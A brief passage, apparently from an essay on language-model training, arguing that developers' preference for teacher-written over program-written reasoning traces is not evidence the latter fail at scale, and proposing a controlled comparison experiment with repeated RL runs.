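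This division of labour suggests that developers see little reason to use program-written reasoning when strong teachers are available, but it is not evidence that such reasoning would fail in a large model. A developer could test this by training one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model on program-written traces and another on a teacher's solutions to the same few thousand puzzles, then running the same RL several times from each checkpoint.
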